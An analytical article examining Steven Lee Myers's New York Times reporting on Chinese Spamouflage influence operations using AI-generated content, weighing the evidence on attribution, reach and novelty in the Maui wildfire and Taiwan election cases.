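# Steven Lee Myers's Reporting on Chinese Influence Operations That Use AI-Generated Content

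## The reporter, the Spamouflage network and how its reach is measured

Steven Lee Myers is a New York Times reporter who covers misinformation and disinformation. Part of his reporting, often written with colleagues, is about Chinese influence operations, which are organised and often covert efforts to shape what people in another country believe or do. Since 2023 he has reported on operations that make some of their material with generative AI, programs that produce images, audio, video or text on request. The operators work largely through inauthentic accounts, which are social media accounts that hide who runs them, usually by posing as ordinary people. Spamouflage, a network linked to the Chinese state, is the largest known collection of such accounts.

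### From Moscow and Beijing to the misinformation beat

Myers joined the Times in 1989. According to his Audible biography, he covered the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House, ran the Baghdad bureau as the American war there wound down, and spent more than seven years in Moscow. He wrote a biography of Vladimir Putin, *The New Tsar*, and later became Beijing bureau chief. In 2022 the paper's business and technology editors assigned him to cover misinformation from San Francisco. In a staff memo published by Talking Biz News, they emphasized his knowledge of the Kremlin and China.

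The Japan Times reprints Myers's articles, and its list of them shows the change of subject. His article of February 13, 2022 was about China's ice hockey team at the Beijing Winter Olympics. Six days later, the newspaper ran his article on the bots and fake accounts promoting the Games.

Myers wrote the bots article with Paul Mozur and Jeff Kao. The Times and ProPublica published it on February 18, ProPublica under the title *How Bots and Fake Accounts Push China's Vision of Winter Olympic Wonderland*. The article is not about AI. The reporters found more than 3,000 Twitter accounts that appeared to be working together, for example by sharing state media posts with identical comments. Many of them supported an account called Spicy Panda, which posted cartoons against a boycott of the Games. One cartoon received 281 reposts, all from accounts that looked fake. The reporters then traced 861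 of Spicy Panda's supporters and found that 90 percent had been created after December 1. These accounts had defended Hong Kong's legislative election before they turned to the Games. Twitter suspended all but one of them shortly after the reporters asked about them.

Early in the article, the reporters wrote that such tools gave China's narrative "arguably greater reach and subtlety than ever before." Their best-documented case suggests otherwise, since Spicy Panda's posts about the Olympics got almost no attention outside the bursts of fake reposts.

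They also spoke to Jack Stubbs of Graphika, a company that analyses social media. Stubbs had been watching a different Chinese network, which Graphika called Spamouflage. It was spreading Olympic videos on Facebook and other foreign platforms.

### What Spamouflage is

The name "Spamouflage" dates from September 2019, when *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests* (Nimmo, Eib and Tamora, 2019) described a set of fake and hijacked accounts on YouTube, Twitter and Facebook. The accounts posted spam, consisting of cats, landscapes and dance clips, as camouflage for political videos. They first targeted Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese billionaire, in 2018, and began targeting the Hong Kong protesters in June 2019.

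Other companies track the same network under different names, so two news stories about it can seem to describe separate operations. Google and its security firm Mandiant call it Dragonbridge. Microsoft has called it Storm-1376 and later Taizi Flood.

For the network's first year or so, Graphika's analysts found no comments, replies or shares except from its own accounts. In *Spamouflage Breakout*, published in February 2021, Nimmo, Hubert and Cheng counted over 1,400 different videos in less than a year and reported that the network had begun to reach some real viewers in the second half of 2020. A few accounts with developed personalities had attracted them. The most successful, "He Jingrun", used a stolen photograph of a young woman. China's ambassador to Iran retweeted it 25 times, and Huawei Europe, with over five million followers, shared one of its videos. Graphika saw no sign that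 either knew the account was fake. Only a handful of the network's many thousands of accounts had such success, and none of them were on Facebook.

### How researchers find a network

An investigation usually starts from something already exposed. In 2019, shortly after Twitter released 3.5 million tweets from accounts it linked to the Chinese state, Graphika's analysts noticed that several of these accounts kept sharing one YouTube channel. They searched YouTube for the exact Chinese headline of one of the channel's videos and found that seven other accounts had posted a video with the same name and visuals in late October 2018. Four of those had uploaded only the first two seconds, probably because of a badly programmed bot, and two of the four had posted the same videos in the same order. The analysts then searched for the video links on Twitter and Facebook, found more accounts there,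 and repeated the process.

Identical wording is the easiest clue to follow. Investigators at Meta, Facebook's owner, reported in 2023 that hundreds of accounts in the network had posted the same "personal" comments, written in the first person, on many different sites. Occasionally a comment included a serial number, as if someone had pasted it from a numbered list.

Timing is another sign of coordination. In Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report*, Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues (2023) plotted when the accounts posted. Activity rose in the mid-morning and early afternoon, Beijing time, stopped for lunch and supper, and picked up again in the evening, which looks like an office schedule. Account creation dates can also cluster, as they did for Spicy Panda's supporters.

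Spamouflage's operators buy accounts in bulk and often leave up old posts that reveal the accounts are recycled. One Facebook Page switched directly from lingerie advertisements in Chinese to posts in English about riots in Kazakhstan. A YouTube channel that had once shown episodes of *The Good Life*, a 1970s British sitcom, posted nothing for more than two years, then resumed in June 2019 in support of Hong Kong's extradition bill.

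Rare language errors help trace posts to the same source. Few people would independently write the headline "Rummors and truth of COVID-19", so a search for it leads to other copies from that source. Operators also wrote "Freud" for "Floyd", and put Chinese headlines on English articles and vice versa.

Any one of these clues can have an innocent explanation. Fans copy slogans, people in one time zone eat lunch at the same hour, and advertisers of dubious products also buy old accounts. Hundreds of accounts that show all four patterns at once are much harder to explain away, but even then the researchers have shown only that somebody is coordinating them.

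### From "coordinated" to "Chinese state"

Attribution, the finding that a particular state, company or group is behind a campaign, requires more evidence. Pro-Beijing content is weak evidence because volunteers or a hired marketing firm could post the same things. Poor quality doesn't settle the question either, although in 2019 Graphika's analysts doubted that a state was behind such a clumsy campaign.

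The platforms tend to hold better evidence. DiResta (2026), who spent years analysing such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that platforms can see internet addresses, login patterns, device information and connections between accounts, while outside researchers can follow an operation from one platform to the next. She adds that the platforms' signals might show that a network operates from China but not who runs it or whether the government directs it.

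In August 2023, Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 Pages, 15 groups and 15 Instagram accounts. Its investigators had started from public reports about activity against a human-rights organisation and found an operation on more than 50 platforms and forums. Groups of accounts run from places hundreds of miles apart in China posted the same material and used the same proxy servers, which disguise where a user is connecting from. The investigators inferred that the groups got their internet access and instructions from a central source. Rosen (2023), in *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration*, announced that Meta had for the first time tied the scattered activity together as one operation and linked it to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement."

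Michigan Public (2023) reported that Meta gave no further details of how it connected the network to the government, and Fortune (2023) noted that Meta named no agency.

Outside sources also support the police connection. In April 2023, American prosecutors charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police. The U.S. Department of Justice's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged* alleges that a Beijing task force called the 912 Special Project Working Group ran thousands of fake personas on topics set by ministry headquarters. The prosecutors did not name Spamouflage, and their charges remain allegations. In August 2023, Stubbs said Graphika had seen public evidence of the group's involvement but had only limited confidence in it.

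OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes an operator who had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations". The status reports pointed to at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Both the paper and Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) tie the operator to Chinese law enforcement. A Chinese government spokesman has denied that China is involved in Spamouflage. The police link still looks likely, though the public evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the accounts belong to one network.

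### Posts, reach, engagement and effect

About 560,000 accounts followed the Pages that Meta removed. The operators had probably bought the Pages with their followers already in place, and those followers were mostly fake accounts from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil, countries the operation was not targeting. Fewer than ten accounts had joined its Facebook groups. Meta's investigators found no sign of substantial engagement from real communities and concluded that Spamouflage "consistently struggled to reach beyond its own (fake) echo chamber."

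News reports on influence campaigns often confuse four quantities. The number of posts published measures the operators' work. Reach is how many real people saw the posts. Engagement means likes, replies and shares, and it is evidence of an audience only when it comes from real users. Effect is any change the campaign caused in what people believe or do.

A hypothetical campaign aimed at American readers has 5,000 accounts that post 20 times each, for a total of 100,000 posts. Nobody opens 70,000 of them. The other 30,000 get ten views each, or 300,000 in all, but 290,000 of those views come from the campaign's own accounts. The remaining 10,000 come from 4,000 real people, some of whom saw several posts. The posts also get 25,000 likes, 50 of them from real users. The campaign reached about one American in 85,000, though a reporter could truthfully write that a Chinese network published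 100,000 posts and drew 300,000 views and 25,000 likes. If one in a hundred of those readers changed their mind, that would be 40 people, and finding them would take a survey or an experiment that compared people who saw the posts with similar people who did not.

Google's *Over 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity disrupted in 2022* covers 53,177 YouTube channels that the company disabled that year. Fifty-eight percent of the channels had no subscribers, and 42 percent of their videos had no views. For 2023, Butler (2024), in *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024*, reported more than 900,000 suspended videos, 30 percent of which had no views. The share of channels without subscribers had risen to 80 percent. Almost all engagement came from the network's other accounts.

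A channel's total also doesn't show which videos drew the views. The channel that once showed *The Good Life* had over 796,000 views when Graphika examined it, but nearly all of them were for the sitcom, and its first video about Hong Kong had 45.

DiResta describes a comparable case on Twitter, where three Chinese and three Iranian networks posted 705,864 tweets aimed at the 2022 American midterm elections. About 84 percent of the tweets got no likes, but one had 31,303 engagements, so a low average does not rule out an occasional popular tweet.

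Low reach is good evidence against mass persuasion but much weaker evidence against intimidation. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that anyone still measuring China's operations by likes and retweets is missing the point. A death threat only has to reach its target. American prosecutors allege that the 912 group sent such threats to a well-known critic of the Chinese government, and that its members drowned out dissidents' video meetings with loud music and screams, none of which view counts would measure.

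The incentives prosecutors describe may also explain why operators carry on without an audience. The group allegedly rewarded officers for running several personas without detection, which does not require persuading anyone. Meta's investigators similarly suspected that Spamouflage's operators "may simply have been trying to achieve a production quota."

After the 2024 American election, Myers told PEN America that disinformation, by which he meant mainly the domestic kind, had shaped the debate, but he was not sure it had decided the outcome.

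### What generative AI can add

A network like this can use generative AI in several ways. Image generators can supply pictures that, unlike He Jingrun's stolen portrait, no search will trace to an earlier owner. Synthetic voices can read a script in many languages, and an artificial presenter can read it from what looks like a news studio. Language models can translate more accurately and write the same comment in many different ways, which removes the language errors and identical wording that researchers have relied on for detection. Shared working hours, recycled accounts and common internet infrastructure are harder to disguise with a text generator.

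All of this makes posts cheaper to produce and more presentable, but it does not by itself bring in readers. Spamouflage was using AI-generated footage by 2022 and added AI-generated images and another artificial news presenter in the first half of 2023, before the Maui campaign that Myers covered that September. Butler found that AI-made videos and images had not brought the network significantly more engagement from real viewers. Mandiant, however, saw more apparently genuine engagement in 2023 with a small set of accounts, mostly on X (formerly Twitter). Some of these accounts used AI-generated images, but they also posed as American residents, copied posts from real users and joined "follow trains", in which accounts agree to follow one another.

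## The Maui wildfire claims, August and September 2023

On August 8, 2023, wildfires on the Hawaiian island of Maui burned more than 2,200 buildings in and around the town of Lahaina and killed about 100 people. *China Sows Disinformation About Hawaii Fires Using New Techniques* (Sanger and Myers, 2023), published in the Times on September 11, described a Chinese influence operation that spread many posts claiming that the United States had caused the fires by testing a secret "weather weapon". The posts included pictures of the fires that appeared to be AI-generated.

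David E. Sanger and Myers argued that this was a rapid change of tactics. China had largely stayed out of the 2016 and 2020 American elections, and its campaigns had mostly defended its policies on Taiwan and other subjects. Now it seemed to be trying more directly to sow discord in the United States.

They credited the discovery to Microsoft, the cybersecurity company Recorded Future, the news-rating company NewsGuard, the University of Maryland and the research institute RAND Corporation. But the five had done quite different work, and the article's details connect only the first three with finding the Chinese posts.

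### Who found what

Recorded Future's *Converging Narratives on Hawaii Wildfires Advance Different Influencers' Objectives* (2023) came out on August 30 and was the first report on the campaign. The accounts claimed that a defector from the American military had told MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, about the weapon, and that the military had tested it on Hawaii to get land for a larger base. Recorded Future found identical text in more than 25 languages on dozens of platforms. Some accounts added a TikTok video that supposedly showed a laser destroying buildings but actually showed a transformer exploding in Chile.

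The analysts judged that people aligned with the Chinese government "likely" ran the network from China. Sanger and Myers left out the qualifier and wrote that Recorded Future had reported a covert campaign by the Chinese government.

NewsGuard published its findings on the same day as the Times. Wang and Xu (2023), in *Pro-China Disinformation Campaign Claims US Started Maui Fires*, counted 85 accounts and blogs on 14 platforms, posting in Chinese and 15 other languages. The earliest version they found was an article that a user in Gansu province posted on the Chinese site 163.com on August 14, at least two days before the story appeared in any other language. Many posts contained the stray string "starter2023-08-14 18:53", apparently a timestamp copied from a shared original, and one Korean article still had Chinese text at the bottom.

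Wang and Xu concluded that Chinese speakers had probably launched the campaign, but they could not determine whether the government was directly involved. Meta recognised some of the Facebook accounts and confirmed in an email to Gizmodo that they belonged to Spamouflage (*Chinese Disinfo Blames Maui Fires on Deadly US 'Weather Weapon'*, 2023).

Microsoft identified the AI-generated pictures and reported the highest language count, 31, including Igbo, Odia and Guarani. Sanger and Myers quoted these findings from a Microsoft report that they did not name. It cannot have been *Sophistication, scope, and scale* (2023), the company's public report of that month, because that report does not mention Maui. It is dated both August 8, the day of the fires, and September 2023, so it may have been finished too early to cover them. Microsoft published its own account of the Maui posts in April 2024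 in *Same targets, new playbooks*, which attributes them to Storm-1376, the company's name for Spamouflage.

Caroline Orr Bueno of the University of Maryland had studied a different message, "Hawaii, not Ukraine", which set American aid to Ukraine against relief for Maui. In *Russia amplifies right-wing influence campaign to undermine support for Ukraine* (2023), published in her newsletter, Weaponized Spaces, she traced the phrase to an account with 37 followers, which posted it twice on August 9 and got 622 views. An hour later, an account with more than 50,000 followers used the phrase and got over 100,000 views. American right-wing influencers then spread it widely, and Russian state media joined in a few days later.

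Orr Bueno suspected that someone had planted the phrase, but she did not trace the first account to Russia. She thought most of the later spread had needed no explicit coordination. Sanger and Myers went further than her evidence when they described a coordinated Russian campaign that began on August 9.

RAND's forecast, *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media* (Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, 2023), was drafted in February and lightly updated in May, before the fires. The Times quoted their warning of a "critical jump forward", by which they meant more plausible messengers, such as thousands of fake people who get local jokes, post pictures of their dogs and only occasionally talk about politics. They considered better fake messages an incremental improvement, and the Maui pictures belong in that category. That October, in *The United States Isn't Ready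 for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino (2023) wrote that humans still appeared to run the Chinese network Meta had exposed, with marginal real-world results.

Later summaries mixed these findings together. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Chinese operatives use AI to spread conspiratorial narratives about Hawaii wildfires* combines the 85 accounts NewsGuard reported with the pictures Microsoft reported, and credits Microsoft with discovering the campaign. Only Microsoft described AI-generated pictures; Recorded Future and NewsGuard did not.

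### How Microsoft identified the pictures

The pictures showed burning coastal roads and houses. Microsoft did not explain how its analysts knew that an AI program had made the pictures, either in the passages the Times quoted or in its 2024 report.

Microsoft's September 2023 report gives some reasons for thinking that other pictures, which suspected Chinese accounts had been posting since about March, were AI-generated. They had the hallmarks of diffusion, a common method of generating images. As Marcellino and colleagues explain, a diffusion program starts with random pixels and gradually removes the noise until the picture matches a written prompt. The results can contain errors that a photograph would not. In one of Microsoft's examples, the Statue of Liberty holds her torch with more than five fingers.

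A picture of a burning road can't be checked for extra fingers, a sign of AI generation. Even for the earlier pictures, Microsoft's *China, North Korea pursue new targets while honing cyber capabilities* (2023) claims only that they "most likely" came from diffusion generators. Sanger and Myers were also cautious, writing that the Maui photographs "appeared" to be AI-generated.

The link to China came from the accounts that posted the pictures. Microsoft's analysts found the pictures on several platforms, including in a Dutch post on Reddit, but only on accounts belonging to the campaign. The operators had probably made the pictures themselves, since pictures taken from the web would usually appear elsewhere too. Where the pictures appeared ties them to the campaign but does not show who ran it.

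It also suggests that the pictures failed. If they appeared nowhere else online, then Microsoft found no real user who had copied and shared them.

### Were they "among the first"?

According to Sanger and Myers, the posts were "among the first" to use AI tools to make a disinformation campaign look authentic. The Japan Times copy has the safer wording "among the first known to have used" them.

Spamouflage itself had used such tools the year before. Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, published in February 2023, describes two videos from late 2022 in which AI-generated presenters read the news for a fictitious outlet called Wolf News. Graphika's analysts first took the presenters for paid actors, but then found one of them in an advertisement for freight brokers, where he introduced himself as an avatar. The operators had almost certainly used Synthesia, a British commercial service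 with subscriptions from $30 a month. None of the videos Graphika identified had more than 300 views.

The Times had also covered this case. On February 7, Satariano and Mozur (2023) reported in *The People Onscreen Are Fake. The Disinformation Is Real* that the case was the first known use of the technology to create fictitious people for a state-aligned campaign.

Influence operations used AI-generated still images before the Maui posts. By early 2023, Graphika had seen a range of operations use them, including faces of people who did not exist. Suspected Chinese operations had also used an image of the Statue of Liberty and similar pictures, which Microsoft dated to March and after.

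The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the Maui posts are an early example of an influence operation passing off AI-generated pictures as photographs of a real news event. Microsoft's 2024 report lists AI-generated photos meant to mislead among the ways Storm-1376's campaigns had changed since the previous September. None of these sources establishes which campaign did this first.

### Was China changing its aims?

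The evidence for a sudden change of tactics is weaker. Microsoft's September report describes Chinese accounts that had posed as American voters before the 2022 midterm elections. One, impersonating a conservative, uploaded a Black Lives Matter graphic seven hours after an automated account in the network had posted it. One of the Wolf News videos attacked the American government over gun violence. Recorded Future's analysts noted that the weather-weapon story strongly resembled the network's other recent attempts to exploit conspiracy theories.

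Brian Liston, a researcher at the company, told the Times that the campaign was "going into a new direction", towards conspiracy theories with no direct connection to Chinese interests such as Taiwan. His description is fair, but the trend had started well before the fires.

The choice of languages also weakens the argument that the campaign was meant to divide Americans, since few Americans read Odia or Guarani. Sanger and Myers acknowledged that the campaign seemed aimed at a global audience, and that it also seemed intended to make the United States look reckless and militaristic. That aim fits the posts better than dividing Americans does, and it departs less from ordinary propaganda.

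### How many people saw the posts

Sanger and Myers gave no numbers for the campaign's impact. They wrote in their sixth paragraph that it was "difficult to measure", though few social media users seemed to have engaged with the most outlandish theories.

Wang and Xu reported that by September 5, the posts that displayed a view count had 40 views in total. The true number must be higher, because sites such as Medium and Quora did not show views. The campaign as a whole had 564 likes, comments, reposts and other interactions.

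Many of the interactions were also fake. One tweet in Korean had no likes but 341 reposts, all from Arabic-language accounts. It had more than 90 replies, most of them unrelated compliments such as "You really look gorgeous". This tweet accounts for about three-quarters of the campaign's interactions if NewsGuard's total includes it.

Meta told Gizmodo that the accounts had failed to reach real audiences on Facebook. Microsoft had reported in September that AI-generated pictures drew higher engagement from real users, but it was discussing the earlier American ones and gave no figures. By April 2024, Microsoft had put its findings on Chinese AI-generated content under the heading "AI surges (but fails to sway)".

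The article's sentence on reach was accurate, but a reader who had seen the number 40 would probably have formed a different impression of China's "increasingly resourceful information warriors".

### The American rumours came first

On August 10, the American internet personality Stew Peters wrote that only a directed-energy weapon, such as a high-powered laser, could have destroyed Lahaina so thoroughly. Recorded Future found that the post had over 430,000 views and 1,700 reposts by the end of the month. By NewsGuard's count, the whole Chinese campaign had about a third as many interactions as that post had reposts.

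*Photo used to claim ‘direct energy assault’ started Hawaii wildfires* (Cercone, 2023) showed on August 11 that one supposed photo of the attack had circulated since 2018 and that another was of a SpaceX rocket launch. The same day, an Instagram user posted a video claiming that an energy weapon had been used in a plot to turn Maui into a "smart island". The video had 24,000 likes by August 14, the date of the earliest Chinese post that NewsGuard found.

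The Chinese accounts joined a rumour that Americans had already made popular. Recorded Future suspected a "feedback loop", in which the Chinese network amplified American extremists, who then cited or reposted its material. It is plausible that the network amplified the extremists. As evidence that the extremists also used the network's material, the analysts pointed out that both had used the same footage, but both could have taken it from elsewhere. The Associated Press was already debunking the video from Chile on August 14. Recorded Future does not describe any American posts that include the MI6 story.

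The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Mistrust on cause of Maui fire fueled by Chinese disinformation* (2023) nevertheless blamed China for stoking disinformation that played "a major role" in survivors' mistrust. It relied on the Times article and on politicians. Angus McKelvey, a state senator who had lost his home in Lahaina, said that survivors were listening to wild theories without knowing that China had spread them. Gene Ward, a state representative from Oahu, had met constituents who believed in laser beams or microwaves, which sounds more like the American version. On September 8, Mazie Hirono, a U.S. senator, said that foreign governments had "likely" coordinated disinformation to keep residents from seeking federal aid. Three days later, on the day of the Times article, she named Russia and China. None of the three politicians identified a survivor who had seen a Chinese post.

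The rumours reached Lahaina. In NPR's *How rumors and conspiracy theories got in the way of Maui's fire* (2023), Danilo Andres, whose house had survived, described a rumour that a satellite would target the remaining homes, and said people were moving out of a hotel because of it. Another resident's children were afraid of a military takeover. But NPR found that researchers worried more about domestic sources than foreign ones, and that residents had their own reasons for distrust, including a disorganised federal response and long-standing fears of losing their land.

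This coverage contains no evidence that any survivors saw a Chinese post, though some may have. The American versions were much easier to find. The claim that China fuelled the distrust in Lahaina is therefore unsupported.

### The Chinese denial

On September 18, a reporter asked Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, about the Times article. According to Xinhua's *China urges US media to stop spreading disinformation* (2023), Mao called it "not factual at all". Mao said that the weather-weapon theory had first come from American media, that some Chinese outlets and social media accounts had merely cited or reposted it, and that it was the Times that was spreading disinformation.

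Voice of America, a broadcaster funded by the American government, rated this false. Its *China Boosts Anti-US Conspiracy Theory About Maui Fire* (2023) confirmed that posts with identical wording had appeared on several Chinese websites from around August 14. Its fact-checkers also found an August 24 article on the Chinese portal Sohu claiming that MI6 had solved the case after "months of investigation", although the fires had started only 16 days earlier.

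Mao had a point that VOA did not really answer, since Americans were blaming an energy weapon for the fires before the first known Chinese post. However, the MI6 story was a new invention, and the earliest known version is Chinese. The general idea had also appeared in China before, as Recorded Future found that Chinese social media users had blamed an American weather weapon for a typhoon in July 2021. Fake accounts also published the same text in dozens of languages, which reposting foreign news does not require.

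VOA's evidence is also incomplete because identical posts on Chinese websites do not show that the government ordered them. Meta's identification of some of the accounts as Spamouflage is better evidence of a state connection, but its strength depends on the evidence linking that network to the Chinese police.

### "Russia in 2015"

Clint Watts, the head of Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, told the Times that China was building covert accounts. He compared this to "Russia in 2015", when Russia was preparing the fake accounts it would use in the 2016 American election. The comparison suggested that something much bigger might follow in 2024.

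At the end of November 2023, Meta announced that it had removed 4,789 Facebook accounts run from China that impersonated Americans and criticised both sides of American politics (Poynter, 2023). After a train carrying molten sulfur derailed in Kentucky that month, Storm-1376 tried the Maui approach again and suggested that the American government was hiding something.

In April 2024, Microsoft reported a "small yet steady" increase in fake American personas on X and attributed the accounts to the Chinese Communist Party with moderate confidence. Some asked their followers which presidential candidates they supported. Microsoft's *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* (2024) describes these questions as polling Americans on what divides them most, but the full report says the accounts may just have wanted replies.

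These personas fit Watts's comparison better than the Maui accounts, which pasted machine-translated spam into Quora and Tripadvisor. The personas had also started posting under their current identities in early 2023, months before the fires.

The comparison also leaves out Russia's hacking. In 2016, Russia combined hacking with fake accounts, and Microsoft's September 2023 report noted that China had not been seen to combine the two. China also had not found much of an audience. Seven months before the 2024 election, Microsoft still rated the impact of Chinese AI-generated content on audiences as low.

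## Taiwan's election and the pro-China YouTube network, November 2023 to January 2024

On January 13, 2024, Taiwanese voters chose a president and a new legislature. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and its influence operations there often attack the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which favours close ties with the United States and distance from Beijing. On November 26, 2023, the Times published *Can Taiwan Continue to Fight Off Chinese Disinformation?*, by Tiffany Hsu, Amy Chang Chien and Myers. They expected a new wave of disinformation but thought Taiwan was ready for it.

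They based their confidence on Taiwan's fact-checkers, government investment, media literacy partnerships and sceptical public. The Taipei Times summary of the article quotes them calling the fact-checking community "one of the world's most mature".

They also reported that Chinese operations were getting harder to spot. Posts looked "increasingly subtle and organic" and had shifted from relations with China to domestic subjects such as local services and health. Citing RAND research, they wrote that China was buying established Taiwanese accounts and paying influencers. China could also make better use of AI than it could during the 2020 election, and the Hong Kong protests no longer distracted it.

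The reporters' evidence for Taiwan's resilience was that earlier Chinese efforts had "struggled to sway public opinion", but weak propaganda would also fail against an unprepared public. The Maui posts, for example, found almost no audience, and no one attributes that to fact-checkers in Hawaii. Some fact-checkers and watchdog groups also told the Times that they worried about apathy, since few Taiwanese had used their services in past elections.

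### What the Tsai video proves

The article opens with videos in which President Tsai Ing-wen seemed to advertise cryptocurrency investments. According to the copy in The Japan Times, her mouth appeared blurry, her voice was unfamiliar, and she used a term common in China but rare in Taiwan. Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau said the video was "almost certainly a deepfake" and "potentially" the work of Chinese agents.

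The blurred mouth suggests that the video was fake, because lip-sync programs keep the original footage and redraw the mouth to match new audio, so errors tend to show up there. But heavy compression can also blur a mouth. The blur also doesn't show who made the video, since anyone in any country can use a lip-sync program.

The voice has the same limits. If it doesn't sound like Tsai, she probably didn't say the words, but the voice could be a poor clone or a human impersonator's.

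The vocabulary is the only clue to the videos' origin. BlockTempo, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the speakers kept using *ruanjian*, the mainland word for software, where a Taiwanese speaker would normally say *ruanti*. Tsai is very unlikely to have made that mistake, which suggests that someone else wrote the script. The writer may have been from mainland China, but a translation program that defaults to mainland usage would produce the same word. A later news story in the AI Incident Database listed the word as a sign of a deepfake, which confuses the question of who wrote the script with the question of whether the video was faked.

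The police also had results from forensic software indicating that the clips were fabricated, and many of the fake videos came from internet addresses in China. But an address is weak evidence of who is behind a post. Chang, Wang and Fang (2024), in *US-skepticism and transnational conspiracy in the 2024 Taiwanese presidential election*, found accounts on PTT, a Taiwanese forum, that had American addresses but were busiest at the same time of day as Taiwanese users, probably because they were using a VPN to hide their location. Even a genuine Chinese address does not show whether a post came from the government or from ordinary criminals.

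The videos were more likely the work of criminals than of a political operation. In its statement of November 17, the bureau treated them as investment fraud. They promised $20,000 a month for an investment of $250 and ended with a link, according to Coinlive, another cryptocurrency site. The same series also impersonated Morris Chang, the founder of the chipmaker TSMC, and, according to a fact-check shared on Cofacts, a crowd-sourced checking service, Elon Musk, whom a political operation would have little reason to impersonate.

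The fraud continued after the election. In July 2024, the Taiwan FactCheck Center (2024) examined another fake video of Tsai giving investment tips. It traced the footage to her National Day speech of October 2023, in which she says nothing about her investments. The account that posted the fake had apparently belonged to a small Spanish publisher before someone hijacked it.

Finding the original is better proof that a video is fake than any detection program's result. The Criminal Investigation Bureau tested a video that supposedly showed Vice Premier Cheng Wen-tsan entering a hotel room with a woman. One program found no signs of a deepfake because the resolution was poor, and another put the probability of a deepfake at 65 percent. Taipei Times (2023) reported that the bureau called the result "inconclusive".

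The evidence on the Tsai video therefore supports only the word "potentially." To show that Chinese agents made the video, investigators would have needed something like payment records for the advertisements or a link to a known network. The reporters hedged properly, but a probable scam was an odd choice to open an article about political interference.

### AI-generated content before the vote

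Li (2023), in *Seeing is not believing*, reviewed the fake audio and video that the Taiwan FactCheck Center had seen by mid-December. Most of it was "cheap fakes", such as photoshopped documents and old footage with false captions, and Li discussed only three deepfakes.

In August, several news organisations received a 58-second recording by email. In it, a voice like that of Ko Wen-je, the Taiwan People's Party (TPP) candidate, claimed that people had been paid to welcome Lai Ching-te, the DPP candidate, on a visit to the United States. In November, an obscure YouTube account posted a video in which Lai appeared to praise a possible alliance between his rivals. In the original, Lai had said that his rivals did not represent mainstream opinion.

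The third deepfake showed the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, telling the Taiwanese not to "mess up the voting". One of the earliest accounts to post it regularly mocked Xi, so it probably began as satire. Other users then added text to make it look as if Xi supported the opposition candidates. Li does not trace any of these fakes to the Chinese state.

More fakes appeared in the last weeks of the campaign. *Seeing is not believing (part II)* (Li, 2024) describes a synthetic recording of Lai calling himself "immoral Lai", and a 2022 television interview with the American congressman Rob Wittman, dubbed so that he seemed to endorse Lai. Facebook posts presented the supposed endorsement as the first time the United States had taken sides. Most Taiwanese don't know what Wittman sounds like, which made this fake harder to catch than one of Lai.

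In The Hill's *China's AI-driven election meddling in Taiwan points to 2024 risks in US*, the FactCheck Center's editor-in-chief, Eve Chiu, blames China for manipulating Wittman's words. Li's article gives only a private TikTok account as the likely source.

In another video, an AI-generated host claimed that Lai had mistresses and had children with them. The FactCheck Center found 101 fake accounts that had posted, shared or commented on it, 98 of which had first posted between September and December 2022. This suggests that the accounts were coordinated but doesn't show who was behind them.

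The largest known AI campaign promoted *The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen*, an e-book that falsely accused the outgoing president of corruption and promiscuity. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, traced the campaign across platforms in *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024). Someone had uploaded the 318-page book to Zenodo, a repository for research data, and from January 2 fake accounts flooded social media with posts about it. Between January 4 and 10, YouTube channels posted at least 490 videos that referred to the book. YouTube later suspended all the channels.

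In many of the videos, AI-generated presenters read from the book. ASPI's analysts traced one presenter to D-ID, an American company that offered it only to paying subscribers. They traced another video to an app from the Chinese company Mobvoi. Ferenczy and Lau, in *From Taipei to Brussels*, count more than 20 AI-generated versions, including one in Cantonese.

ASPI judged that Spamouflage was probably behind the campaign. Its analysts had already linked accounts that attacked Lai to the network, because the accounts had taken part in earlier Spamouflage campaigns and tended to post between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Beijing time. Operators linked to Spamouflage had also used Zenodo before, for a document claiming that Covid-19 came from the United States. The book's remaining metadata showed that its author had used a Chinese word processor rarely found outside the mainland. Ferenczy and Lau also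 point to errors typical of text converted from the mainland's simplified characters to Taiwan's traditional ones. The author, who wrote as "Lin Leshu", remains unidentified.

The book had over 27,000 downloads, according to Ferenczy and Lau, though some may have come from the operators. Jao (2026) reports in *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* that Google's analysts found the campaign had "practically no engagement from organic users".

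### Microsoft's "first"

Microsoft's April 2024 report describes fake audio of Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics maker Foxconn, who had withdrawn from the presidential race in November. On election day, Spamouflage posted recordings on YouTube in which Gou appeared to endorse another candidate, though he had endorsed nobody. Fact-checkers had already debunked a forged letter with the same message that had circulated a few days earlier.

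Microsoft's analysts called the voice in the recordings "likely" AI-generated because Gou had made no such statement. That shows the recordings were fake, but a human mimic could also have made them. YouTube acted before the recordings reached many users.

The network also promoted AI-generated memes that accused Lai of embezzlement and counted down the days until voters could remove the DPP. The memes used simplified characters, although Taiwan uses traditional ones. One of the network's AI-generated news presenters also appeared in videos blaming the United States and India for unrest in Myanmar.

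Microsoft wrote that this was the first time its analysts had seen a state use AI-generated content to try to influence a foreign election. That claim covers less than the report's timeline of AI-generated content in the election might suggest. Spamouflage amplified several of the items, but Microsoft attributes the creation of content to it in "at least two campaigns".

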